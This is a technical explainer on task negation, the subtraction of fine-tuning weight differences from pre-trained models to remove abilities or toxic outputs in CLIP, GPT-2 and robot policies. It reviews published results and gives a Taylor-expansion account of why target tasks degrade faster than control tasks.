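# Why subtracting a task vector removes a behavior with limited damage elsewhere

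## Task vectors, subtraction and the measures of success

A task vector is the difference between a neural network's weights after training on a task and its weights before that training. Adding the vector to the original weights reproduces the effect of the training, so the network gets better at the task. Subtracting it makes the network worse at the task, and often reduces performance on other tasks far less. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) proposed subtraction as a way to remove unwanted behaviors, such as writing toxic text, recognizing faces or reading personal information out of photographs. Once a fine-tuned copy of the model exists, the edit requires only arithmetic on the weights and no further training.

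### Weights, pre-training and fine-tuning

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple operations, mostly multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its weights. The designer chooses how the weights are arranged (the architecture), and training sets their values. For task vectors, one can ignore the arrangement and write all the weights in a fixed order as a single long list, θ. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has about 175 billion weights. Two models with the same architecture have lists of the same length with matching positions, so one can subtract one list from the other entry by entry.

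Training changes a model's weights in small steps, each meant to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. Developers usually train in two stages. Pre-training uses a huge, general dataset and produces the pre-trained weights, θ0. Fine-tuning starts from θ0 and continues on a much smaller dataset chosen for one purpose. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change, so the total change has one entry per weight.

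Storing a change of that size for every task is expensive, and many developers use a shortcut from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation). Most of a network's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes a pre-trained matrix W0, with d rows and k columns, and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W0, and the fine-tuned matrix is W0 + BA. The number r, the rank, is small. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, W0 has about 151 million entries, while A and B at rank 2 have about 49,000 between them. B starts at zero, so the model begins fine-tuning exactly where pre-training left it. For a reader of task vectors the useful fact is that BA, with whatever constant the training applied to it, already is the task vector for that matrix. (That constant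 involves a number which Hu and colleagues also call α. It has nothing to do with the α below.)

### Subtraction as extrapolation

Ilharco and colleagues define a task as a dataset together with the loss used for fine-tuning on it. On this definition "writing toxic comments" is as much a task as recognizing traffic signs. The task vector is

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ0

taken entry by entry, and task negation replaces the pre-trained weights θ0 with

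θ0 − ατ, with α above zero.

The scaling coefficient α sets how much of the task vector to subtract. Ilharco and colleagues write it as λ, while Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) use α in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*.

The pre-trained and fine-tuned models lie on the straight line θ0 + sτ, at s = 0 and s = 1 respectively. Values of s between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two models. Task negation uses negative values of s, which extrapolate past the pre-trained model, away from the fine-tuned one, into a region that neither stage of training reached.

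Suppose a model has three weights, which are (0.50, −1.00, 2.00) after pre-training and (0.90, −0.80, 2.00) after fine-tuning. The task vector is the difference, τ = (0.40, 0.20, 0.00).

| Model | s | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 0.90 | −0.80 | 2.00 |
| Pre-trained | 0 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| Negated, α = 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.30 | −1.10 | 2.00 |
| Negated, α = 1 | −1 | 0.10 | −1.20 | 2.00 |

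Subtraction moves each weight in the opposite direction from fine-tuning, in proportion to how far fine-tuning moved it. The third weight stays the same because fine-tuning did not change it. The second ends up further from zero than it began, so subtraction is not the same as setting weights to zero. At α = 1, the edited model is the same distance from the pre-trained model as the fine-tuned model is, in the opposite direction.

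Task negation subtracts τ from the original weights, to which τ was never added. Subtracting τ from the *fine-tuned* weights only undoes the fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues note that this allows switching tasks by subtracting one BA and adding another. To get a vector for removing a behavior, the developer first trains a copy of the model to do *more* of it. Ilharco and colleagues, who wanted less toxic text, fine-tuned a model on online comments with high toxicity scores and then subtracted the resulting vector from the original weights.

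The method requires entries to match one to one, so all the models involved need the same architecture. Ilharco and colleagues also used only models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, and they avoided fine-tuning that adds new weights, because those would have no counterpart in θ0.

### The models

Much of the evidence comes from the image model CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) pre-trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for a text, and pre-training pushes the two lists to be similar when the image and text belong together. To classify a picture, one writes a short text for each possible class, such as "A photo of a dog", and takes the class whose text matches best. The class names can be anything,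 so CLIP can attempt a new classification task without being trained on it. This also suits task vectors, because Ilharco and colleagues could keep the text-derived classifier frozen and fine-tune the rest without adding new weights. The experiments use the versions ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/14.

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model, to predict the next word of a text from all the words before it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a training set of 8 million web pages and several model sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion weights.

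The third kind of model is a vision-language-action policy, which controls a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction ("open the drawer") into movements. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to remove single skills from such policies in simulation. They computed each task vector as usual, by subtracting the base model from an expert trained on one skill with LoRA. But unlike in the definition above, they then subtracted the vector from a different model, one already trained on all ten skills of their main benchmark. That model need not lie on the line between the base and the expert. It had also been trained on the skill deliberately, whereas CLIP's ability at a target task comes only from general pre-training.

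### Scores

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible class. In CLIP, the logit is the similarity between the image and the text, multiplied by a constant. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier picks the class with the highest logit.

The margin is the logit of the right class minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. It is positive when the model answers correctly and negative when it makes a mistake. Suppose a model classifying a handwritten 7 gives logits of 24.1 for "seven", 23.6 for "one" and less for everything else. The margin is 0.5. An edit that lowers the first logit by 0.3 and raises the second by 0.3 brings the margin to −0.1, and the model answers "one" instead. Accuracy is the share of inputs with a positive margin, so an edit can shrink margins a good deal before accuracy changes.

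Chance accuracy is the accuracy of guessing without looking at the input. It is 10% for ten equally common digits and would be 0.1% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. If some classes are more common than others, always naming the most common one does better than guessing uniformly. A model with no information about a task should be expected to score around chance rather than zero. An accuracy clearly below chance is a little odd, because missing the right answer that reliably takes some information about what it is.

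A language model has no single right answer to score, so researchers use perplexity. Take the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next in a text, average the logarithms of those probabilities, change the sign and exponentiate:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(word i | the words before it) )

A model that gave every actual next word a probability of 1/16 would have a perplexity of 16, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. On WikiText-103, a test set of Wikipedia articles, OpenAI reported a perplexity of 17.48 for GPT-2.

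For robots, the score is the success rate, the share of full attempts in which the robot finishes the job. Wang and colleagues mostly ran 20 attempts per skill, so a measured 0 out of 20 is compatible, by their own intervals, with a true success rate as high as 16%.

### Target and control

Studies of task negation score every edited model on at least a target task, where performance should fall, and a control task, where it should stay the same. The control task is needed because overwriting the weights with random numbers would also lower performance on the target. Collateral damage is any loss outside the target, and an edit has good locality if it changes the target and little else.

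Ilharco and colleagues used ImageNet as the control for their image experiments and perplexity on WikiText-103 for their text experiments. Each dataset stands in for everything else the model can do, so an edit could leave ImageNet accuracy unchanged and still badly damage an ability that nobody measured. Wang and colleagues used every skill except the target as a control, nine for each edit on their main benchmark, and reported the worst of the nine along with the average. They also argue that a robot must be tested on full attempts at a task, since each action changes what the camera sees next and a small error in one movement can grow.

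### Choosing α

As α grows, performance falls on the target task and eventually on other tasks too. The usual rule for choosing α for CLIP comes from Ilharco and colleagues, who test values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and measure control accuracy at each value on held-out data. They keep the largest α at which the model retains at least 95% of the pre-trained model's control accuracy. The largest CLIP model in their experiments scores 75.5% on ImageNet before editing, so the edited model must score at least 0.95 × 75.5, or about 71.7%, which allows a drop of up to 3.8 percentage points.

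Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues kept the 95% threshold and describe their result as the lowest target accuracy that meets it. This criterion gives the same α as long as target accuracy keeps falling as α rises. For GPT-2, Ilharco and colleagues tried values of α in steps of 0.1 and chose the largest that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original.

The rule caps the measured collateral damage in advance, so a control score just above the floor mostly reflects the rule. The informative result is how far the target score fell within that limit. Because α = 0 always passes, the rule always returns an answer, but for a vector that does general harm, α will be small and the target score will hardly change. Choosing α requires control data, although the subtraction itself does not.

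Wang and colleagues reversed the rule by fixing the target's success rate and letting the damage vary. They looked for the smallest α at which the target's success rate is 0% and, subject to that, the highest average success on the controls. They also allowed α to exceed 1. Control scores from the robot study and the CLIP studies therefore measure different things, and it would be a mistake to compare them as measures of how local task negation is.

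### What the scores leave open

When an edited model does badly on the target task and well on the control task, the drop on the target still needs explaining. Fine-tuning produces τ because moving in that direction improves target performance, but it does not test the opposite direction. Also, τ represents what fine-tuning added, whereas an edited CLIP model loses an ability it had before fine-tuning.

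Explaining why subtraction lowers performance on the target task does not necessarily explain why it spares the control task, since a crude enough edit would lower both. The sparing seems stranger, because full fine-tuning can change every weight and the model uses those same weights for everything it does. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues explain it with a property they call weight disentanglement, which means roughly that each task vector changes the model's outputs only on its own task's inputs.

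Accuracy on the target task also can't distinguish a model that has lost an ability from one that still has it in its weights but no longer shows it. The two can have exactly the same accuracy, and no choice of α or control task will reveal the difference.

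## What the first image and text experiments found

Ilharco and colleagues first tried task negation on eight image-classification tasks. Two involve recognizing digits, which are handwritten in MNIST and photographed on house fronts in SVHN. EuroSAT and RESISC45 involve identifying the kind of land or site in an image taken from above. The other four involve identifying the exact model of a car (Cars), the texture of a surface (DTD), the type of German traffic sign (GTSRB) and the kind of scene, such as a church or a tower (SUN397).

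For each task, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of CLIP for 2,000 steps on batches of 128 images. They then subtracted the task vector, choosing α by the 95% rule. They did this for three sizes of CLIP, which makes 24 edited models. In the largest size, ViT-L/14, average accuracy on the target tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. The scores for each task, in percent, were:

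| Target task | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned | Negated | ImageNet after negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.4 | 99.8 | 2.69 | 74.9 |
| GTSRB | 50.6 | 99.3 | 6.45 | 72.2 |
| SVHN | 58.6 | 98.0 | 6.71 | 72.7 |
| EuroSAT | 60.2 | 99.2 | 7.33 | 73.3 |
| RESISC45 | 71.0 | 96.9 | 19.7 | 72.9 |
| DTD | 55.4 | 83.7 | 26.7 | 72.2 |
| Cars | 77.8 | 92.8 | 32.0 | 72.4 |
| SUN397 | 68.3 | 82.4 | 50.8 | 72.6 |

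Results varied widely across the tasks in the average. The edited model gets almost every handwritten digit wrong, but it still picks the right scene out of 397 about half the time, so the edit did little to stop CLIP from recognizing scenes. On the three tasks with ten classes (MNIST, SVHN and EuroSAT), accuracy fell below the 10% expected from uniform guessing, which matters for judging whether the model has lost the ability.

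Negation reduced target accuracy less in the smaller models. The average fell from 55.2% to 21.3% in ViT-B/16 and from 48.3% to 24.0% in ViT-B/32. The largest model had the highest accuracy before negation and the lowest after it, a drop of about 46 points, compared with 24 in the smallest.

### How much the 95% rule guarantees

Most of the ImageNet scores are just above the floor, as the rule implies. For ViT-L/14, seven of the eight edited models ended within 1.6 points of the 71.7% floor. For ViT-B/32, the floor is about 60.2%, and all eight ended between 60.2% and 61.4%. MNIST in ViT-L/14 is an exception, because subtracting its vector lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.6 points. The search stopped at α = 1, so it presumably ended there with most of the allowed drop unused.

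The drop on the target tasks needs something to compare against, and Ilharco and colleagues used random vectors. For each layer of the network they drew random numbers from a normal distribution and rescaled them so that the random vector was exactly as long as the task vector in that layer. They then chose α in the same way as before. Their other baseline, gradient ascent, continues training on the target data but adjusts the weights to raise the loss. Averaged over the eight tasks, the scores in percent were:

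| Model | Edit | Target tasks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | None | 48.3 | 63.4 |
| | Random vector | 45.7 | 61.5 |
| | Task negation | 24.0 | 60.9 |
| | Gradient ascent | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 55.2 | 68.3 |
| | Random vector | 53.1 | 66.0 |
| | Task negation | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| | Gradient ascent | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | None | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| | Random vector | 60.9 | 72.9 |
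| | Task negation | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| | Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 |

ViT-L/14 gives the cleanest comparison because subtracting the random vectors and subtracting the task vectors both lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points. The random vectors lowered target accuracy by 3.9 points, and the task vectors lowered it by 45.8, nearly twelve times as much. In the smaller models, ImageNet accuracy was slightly higher after the random edits than after the task vector edits, which favors the task vectors a little in the comparison, but far too little to explain the gap.

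The same difference appears over the whole range of α. As α grows, a random vector lowers target and control accuracy together, roughly in a straight line toward zero. A task vector lowers target accuracy first, so at some values of α the model does badly on the target and well on ImageNet. Ilharco and colleagues found no such values for random vectors.

This makes it unlikely that the target tasks are simply more fragile than ImageNet. Fragility does play some part, since a random vector lowered ViT-L/14's accuracy on SVHN from 58.6% to 47.1%, a much larger loss than on any other task. Random noise is also a fairly weak control because it lacks the structure of the weight changes that training produces. Subtracting the task vector of an unrelated task would be a stricter test, because that vector would have this structure.

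In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) fixed the strength of their edits beforehand, so the control loss was itself a result. They used a method related to task negation. They recorded how fine-tuning one model changed the similarities between images and class names, then edited the last layer of a different model to produce the opposite changes. Across 240 such edits, accuracy fell by an average of 35.2 points on the target task and 4.5 points on the control task, CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The models and control task differ from those of the 2022 experiments, so the two sets of figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, accuracy fell far more on the target than on the control, even though Park and Cho didn't tune the strength for each edit.

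### Gradient ascent and a fairer comparison

On average, gradient ascent removes the target ability and nearly everything else. All three models ended at 2.13% accuracy on DTD, which has 47 classes, and 0.25% on SUN397, which has 397. A classifier that gives the same answer for every picture would score about the same. ViT-L/14's average ImageNet accuracy of 16.3% comes almost entirely from the two digit tasks. Its ImageNet accuracy was still 67.0% after ascent on MNIST and 57.2% after ascent on SVHN, but below 5% after ascent on each of the other six tasks.

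But the comparison is unfair to gradient ascent. The researchers stopped negation when ImageNet accuracy reached the floor, but ran gradient ascent for as long as ordinary fine-tuning, with the same settings. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the right class, so it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Gradient ascent can therefore keep moving the weights long after the model has stopped classifying any target image correctly.

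In an appendix, Ilharco and colleagues gave gradient ascent a similar adjustment. Instead of taking the final weights, they moved only part of the way toward them from the pre-trained weights:

θ0 + s(θ_ascent − θ0), with s between 0 and 1.

These intermediate models kept much more of their ImageNet accuracy and gave better trade-offs between target and control than task negation did. The plain gradient ascent baseline therefore understates how well gradient ascent can work, and negation was not the best edit even in the experiments that introduced it. Negation also did not clearly take less compute, since both edits need one round of training on the target data and then a search for the right strength. The two edits move the weights in different directions because negation reverses a weight change that lowered the loss, while gradient ascent changes the weights to raise it.

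### Why some tasks resist

SUN397 was the hardest task to remove in every model size, and Cars came second. This may be because both use photographs that resemble those in ImageNet, the control task. If the target and control share content, removing the target also damages the control, so the 95% rule stops the edit early.

To test this, Ilharco and colleagues removed the overlapping classes from ImageNet and repeated the measurement with ViT-L/14. They dropped every class under "wheeled vehicle" in ImageNet's concept hierarchy for Cars, and every class under "structure" and "geological formation" for SUN397. The target score stayed at 32.0% on Cars and fell from 50.8% to 48.1% on SUN397, so shared classes can explain very little of the resistance. However, the filter relied on class names, so the remaining images may still overlap with the target datasets in content. For example, a photograph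 of a dog may have a building in the background.

The researchers had more success relating the drop in accuracy under negation to the gain from fine-tuning. Tasks that gained more tended to lose more. They suggest that when fine-tuning gains little, the task vector points less clearly toward better performance, so its reverse points less clearly toward worse performance. SUN397 fits this pattern well, with the smallest gain from fine-tuning in ViT-L/14 (14.1 points) and the smallest drop from negation (17.5 points).

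The relationship is loose, though. Across the eight tasks, the correlation is a little over 0.5 in each of the two smaller models but only about 0.25 in ViT-L/14. In ViT-L/14, Cars gained 15.0 points from fine-tuning, hardly more than SUN397, and lost 45.8 from negation. Across model sizes the relationship reverses, since ViT-L/14 gained the least from fine-tuning on average and lost the most from negation.

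Ilharco and colleagues conclude from the correlation that a task vector may be a poor tool for removing a behavior the model already shows strongly, because fine-tuning on that behavior has little left to add. They recommend using the vector from gradient ascent in such cases. This limitation matters for safety because a strong unwanted behavior is usually the one most worth removing. The image results only partly support the warning. ViT-L/14 was already good at MNIST, scoring 76.4%, yet negation removed that ability more completely than any other.

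In another image experiment, the researchers pasted mismatched words onto photographs of scenes and fine-tuned CLIP to read the words. Negating the resulting task vector greatly reduced reading accuracy with little change on ImageNet, especially in the larger models. They also fine-tuned CLIP to identify about a thousand celebrities from close to a million pictures. Negation reduced accuracy less here than it had for reading. The researchers suspect this is because fine-tuning on the faces had produced only small gains. Face recognition was one of the abilities they had hoped to remove, to protect privacy.

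### How much depends on the fine-tuning run

Other researchers have since obtained nearly the same averages. In *NegMerge*, Kim, Han and Choe (2024) repeated the eight-task experiment under the 95% rule. Their target accuracies were 23.6% for ViT-B/32, 20.6% for ViT-B/16 and 19.2% for ViT-L/14, compared with 24.0%, 21.3% and 19.0% in the original experiment.

However, these scores are for the best vector found in a search. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned many copies of ViT-B/32 with different settings, such as the learning rate and image augmentation. Target accuracy after negation varied by up to 15 points across those settings. A developer has to test several fine-tuned models, each at about twenty values of α, to learn how well the method can work. In *Mastering Task Arithmetic*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues also list poor reproducibility and the effort of tuning coefficients among the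 reasons task arithmetic has had limited practical success.

Kim and colleagues used the discarded runs by computing a task vector from each of up to 30 fine-tuned models. They kept only the entries whose sign was the same in every vector, averaged them, set all the others to zero and subtracted the result. The edit changed only 5–10% of the weights but lowered ViT-B/32's average target accuracy to 20.8%, about three points below the result with the best single vector. ImageNet accuracy was still about 60%.

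They also tried the reverse, subtracting only the entries whose signs disagreed between runs. This lowered accuracy on Cars from the pre-trained model's 59.6% to 40.2%, while subtracting only the entries that agreed lowered it to 27.4%. Disagreement between runs is therefore a useful sign that an entry matters less to the target. These entries are not pure noise, though, since subtracting them alone still removed about a third of the accuracy.

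### Toxic text

For the toxicity experiment, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 for five passes on comments with a toxicity score above 0.8. They subtracted the resulting vector, staying within the limit of 0.5 points of perplexity, then sampled 1,000 texts from each model and counted the toxic ones. Every text began with "I don't care if this is controversial" to make toxic continuations more likely.

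| GPT-2 size | Toxic texts before | Toxic texts after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4.8% | 0.8% | 16.4 | 16.9 |
| Medium | 4.3% | 1.8% | 18.5 | 18.9 |
| Small | 3.7% | 2.5% | 25.2 | 25.3 |

Subtracting the task vector reduced the number of toxic texts from GPT-2 Large from 48 to 8 and raised perplexity by 3%. In GPT-2 Medium, the number fell from 43 to 18, while a random vector only reduced it to 42.

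The evidence for GPT-2 Small is weak. Its count fell from 37 to 25, and a random vector brought it to 32. If the samples are independent, chance would produce a gap of twelve or more about one time in eight. The small model's perplexity also rose by only 0.1 points, although the rule allowed 0.5, so the three sizes were not compared at the same increase in perplexity. Larger models had better results, as in the CLIP experiments, but the table doesn't show how much of that trend would remain if perplexity had risen equally in all three.

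After gradient ascent, GPT-2 Medium and Small produced no toxic texts, but their perplexity rose above 10 billion, which means they no longer produced usable language.

All three models rarely produced toxic text at first but easily learned to. Fine-tuning raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.3% to 54.5% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 62.9% in GPT-2 Small. By the researchers' account of when negation works, toxicity in GPT-2 is a favorable case because the behavior is weak initially and fine-tuning increases it greatly. But this account does not explain why the smallest model, whose toxicity rose the most in fine-tuning, improved the least after negation.

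A harder test used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of openings that tend to draw toxic continuations from language models. Ilharco and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each prompt and recorded the toxicity of the worst one. Negation lowered this score too, with little change in perplexity in GPT-2 Large, but plenty of toxicity remained, particularly on the most challenging prompts. Scoring the worst of 25 texts is much stricter than counting single samples. If each text independently has a 0.8% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 is still about 18%. At 4.8%, it would be about 71%.

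In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) later used subtraction as one of several baselines on GPT-2 XL and on three models with about 7 billion weights each: OPT, Falcon and LLaMA2. They trained their toxic model on hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and also tested on hate speech about disabilities, which was not in the training data. Their own method fine-tunes a model on text to which the original GPT-2 assigns a much higher probability than its toxic copy does. To a first approximation, this moves the weights in the same direction as subtracting the toxic vector. They report that it reduced toxicity more than direct subtraction did and preserved fluency better, though they were testing their own method against subtraction. They also found that the settings that best balanced toxicity and fluency differed between models, so α has to be tuned again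 for each one.

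## Why the target task loses accuracy faster than other tasks

Fine-tuning moves the weights by τ, and task negation moves them by −ατ. When the weights change only a little, a network's outputs change roughly in proportion, so moving the weights the opposite way should change the outputs the opposite way. This explains most of the drop in accuracy on the target task. The smaller drop in ImageNet accuracy needs a separate explanation, which depends on the state of the model after pre-training.

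### Reversing the effect of fine-tuning

Let f(x; θ) be the margin on an image x for a model with weights θ. The gradient of f lists how fast the margin changes as each weight changes. Multiplying each entry of the gradient by the change in the matching weight and adding up the products gives the approximate change in the margin. Let c be this sum for the task vector τ. Then

f(x; θ0 + τ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + c

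f(x; θ0 − ατ) ≈ f(x; θ0) − αc

The same c appears in both lines. To first order, subtraction changes each margin by −α times the change that fine-tuning produced.

Suppose a photograph has a margin of 0.5 before fine-tuning and 3.5 after it. Then c is 3, and the margin after negation is 0.5 − 3α, so the edited model misclassifies the photograph once α passes 1/6. A second photograph's margin goes from 3.0 to 3.5. Its margin after negation is 3.0 − 0.5α, which is still 2.5 at α = 1 and reaches zero only at α = 6. The pre-trained model classifies both photographs correctly, but the first tolerates much less negation because fine-tuning supplied 3 of its final margin of 3.5, compared with 0.5 for the second.

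When a model is already good at a task, many of the task's images should resemble the second photograph. The fine-tuning loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the right class, and the size of its gradient with respect to that class's logit is proportional to 1 − p. With only two classes, the first photograph's margin of 0.5 means p is about 0.62, and the second's margin of 3.0 means p is about 0.95. The first photograph's gradient is therefore about eight times as large at the start of fine-tuning. The second photograph contributes little to τ, though its margin may still grow because training on other images changes the same weights. This could be why negation works poorly on behavior the model already shows strongly, as Ilharco and colleagues warn.

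Changes in margin could also explain why the published results show only a loose relationship between the accuracy a task gains in fine-tuning and the accuracy it loses in negation. The first photograph gained three points of margin without raising accuracy, because the model was right both before and after fine-tuning. On MNIST, ViT-L/14 gained 23.4 points of accuracy in fine-tuning and lost 73.7 in negation. That would make sense if the model initially got many digits right by small margins, which fine-tuning then widened. This is a conjecture, because the published scores are accuracies, not margins.

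This account also helps explain accuracy below chance. If fine-tuning raised the right class's score relative to the others on nearly every image, subtraction lowers it on nearly every image, and the model picks the right class less often than random guessing would.

This argument assumes that the first-order approximation is good enough. Ilharco and colleagues point to earlier findings that performance improves steadily along the straight line from the pre-trained to the fine-tuned weights. A smooth loss has a single slope at θ0 along this line, so if a task improves immediately in one direction, it must get worse immediately in the other. The slope at θ0 doesn't determine how far the decline continues. They also compared averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models with averaging their outputs, which would be equivalent if outputs were exactly linear in the weights. The accuracies of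 the two methods had a correlation of 0.99. This is encouraging for the approximation, but it tests points between the fine-tuned models, and negation goes outside that region.

### One step of gradient ascent, and many

Suppose fine-tuning consists of a single step of gradient descent, computed on the whole dataset with learning rate η. Then τ = −η∇L(θ0), where ∇L is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and negation gives

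θ0 − ατ = θ0 + αη∇L(θ0)

In the special case where fine-tuning is a single gradient descent step with learning rate η, subtracting the task vector scaled by α is the same as taking one gradient ascent step with learning rate αη. In the CLIP experiments, however, task negation largely preserved ImageNet accuracy, while gradient ascent usually destroyed it.

The formula for τ comes from Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues' *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025). Their theorems concern adding task vectors, but the formula also applies to subtraction with a change of sign. They prove that if each task gets one full-batch step, adding the vectors with coefficient α gives exactly the same weights as one step of joint training on all the tasks with learning rate αη. After more steps, the two procedures differ by a term proportional to η², plus smaller terms. The η² term comes from curvature. Each task's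 gradient changes as the weights move, and models trained separately move to different weights.

Zhou and colleagues also bound the size of this term for plain feed-forward networks, given limits on the weights, the inputs and the activation functions. The general bound grows with the cube of the product of the layers' limits. With twelve layers and a limit of 2 for each, that factor alone is 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. So the bound gives little assurance that the difference is small in a real model.

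In their experiments on seven image benchmarks, the first pass through the data contributed the largest share of the total gradient length, and the gradients of the first five passes had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the first. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Ilharco and colleagues had also found that task vectors point in nearly their final direction early in fine-tuning. It therefore seems reasonable to think of τ as roughly one long step down the initial gradient. The description is inexact because the theory assumes full-batch gradient descent with a fixed step size, while the CLIP experiments used small batches and the AdamW optimizer, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

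With more than one step, negation and ascent come apart. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights change, and take both ∇L and H at θ0. Two steps of descent give

τ ≈ −2η∇L + η²H∇L

Negation at α = 1 therefore moves the weights by 2η∇L − η²H∇L, while two steps of ascent move them by 2η∇L + η²H∇L, so the curvature term has the opposite sign. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) contains a closely related result, that scaling a multi-step task vector differs from scaling the learning rate. Scaling the vector shrinks the curvature terms in proportion to the coefficient, while scaling the learning rate shrinks them in proportion to the coefficient's square.

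The difference between descent and ascent can grow large, as in a model with one weight, x. Suppose x starts at 1 and the loss is ½hx², which has its minimum at zero. If the step size η is set so that ηh = 0.1, each descent step multiplies x by 0.9 and each ascent step multiplies it by 1.1.

| Steps | x after descent | x after negation, α = 1 | x after ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
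| 10 | 0.35 | 1.65 | 2.59 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 1.995 | 117 |

Descent slows down as it approaches the minimum, so it moves x by at most 1 in total, and negation at α = 1 has the same limit. Ascent speeds up as it moves away from the minimum. After 50 steps, the loss is about four times its starting value under negation and nearly 14,000 times under ascent.

The classification loss has a similar asymmetry. If p is the probability the model gives the correct label, the gradient on that label's logit has size 1 − p. It shrinks during descent, as p rises toward one, and grows toward its maximum during ascent, as p falls. The loss also has no upper bound where ascent could settle, so 2,000 steps of ascent can wreck a model that a single step would barely change.

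The growing pull may also have an advantage. The photograph with a margin of 3.0 contributes little to descent at any stage and equally little to the first step of ascent, but it contributes more to later steps of ascent as its margin shrinks. The total weight change from ascent should therefore reflect the images that the model classified confidently, which contribute little to τ. This might be why moving only part of the way toward the gradient-ascent weights gave better trade-offs than negation did. If so, that would support using this partial move on strong behaviors.

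### Why a small edit does less harm elsewhere

For the control task, the second-order term matters. Near θ0, the loss on any dataset is approximately

L(θ0 − ατ) ≈ L(θ0) − α τ·∇L + ½α² τᵀHτ

where τ·∇L multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and τᵀHτ measures how sharply the loss curves along τ. Both the gradient and the Hessian depend on the dataset.

On the target data, the gradient of the loss is not close to zero, since fine-tuning was able to reduce that loss by gradient descent. τ points in a direction that lowers the loss, so τ·∇L is negative, and subtracting ατ raises the loss in proportion to α.

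Pre-training, by contrast, has already lowered the loss on general data so far that further steps would reduce it only a little. At an exact minimum, the gradient is zero and only the α² term remains. Even near a minimum, a short step in any direction hardly raises the loss.

Suppose the target loss rises by 2α and the control loss by 0.2α². The coefficients are invented for the example.

| α | Rise in target loss | Rise in control loss | Ratio |
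|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 5 |

The ratio is 10/α, so increasing α to remove more of the target ability makes the edit less selective.

This is a derivation, not an experimental result, and its premises need checking for each model. It requires weights near a stationary point of the pre-training loss, where the gradient is zero, and control data similar enough to the pre-training data that the control gradient is also close to zero. GPT-2 fits fairly well, because perplexity on Wikipedia text comes from the same next-word loss that OpenAI used in pre-training. CLIP fits less well, because its pre-training never minimized a classification loss on ImageNet, so the ImageNet gradient may not be small.

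It may seem contradictory that the weights can be at a minimum while the target loss still has a slope. But pre-training minimizes an average. If target-like data make up a share q of the pre-training data, a zero gradient overall means that

q∇L_target + (1 − q)∇L_rest = 0

The gradient on the rest is then −q/(1 − q) times the gradient on the target. With q at 0.1%, an edit that raises the target loss by 2α lowers the loss on everything else by only about 0.002α to first order. The target can have a steep slope because it has so little weight in the average loss. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) uses the same cancellation between data to forget and data to keep, followed by a Taylor expansion like the one above. Its method weights the correction by the Hessian, whereas task negation ignores curvature.

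The closest use of the quadratic argument for task vectors is in *A Second-Order Perspective on Model Compositionality and Incremental Learning* by Porrello, Bonicelli and colleagues (2024). They expand the loss around θ0, assuming that θ0 is a local minimum of the average loss over all tasks. Within this approximation, they derive that a weighted average of fine-tuned models has a loss no higher than the weighted average of their separate losses.

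To limit the harm to other tasks, Porrello and colleagues add a fine-tuning penalty based on ½τᵀFτ, where τ is the task vector and F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights. This quantity approximates how far the predictions move from those of the pre-trained model. Replacing τ with −ατ multiplies it by α² on target inputs as well as on others, so this scaling alone can't explain why the target task loses accuracy faster. Porrello and colleagues also mention techniques for bringing the base model to a minimum of the loss, since it may not already be at one.

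Both arguments hold only if the edit is small. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows, for a related unlearning method, that the quadratic approximation gets worse as the weights move further. In *Task Vector Bases*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) found that task vectors for two versions of CLIP were between 0.33% and 0.65% as long as the pre-trained weights. Such changes are enough to turn a mediocre classifier into an excellent one, so a small relative length doesn't establish that the approximation holds.

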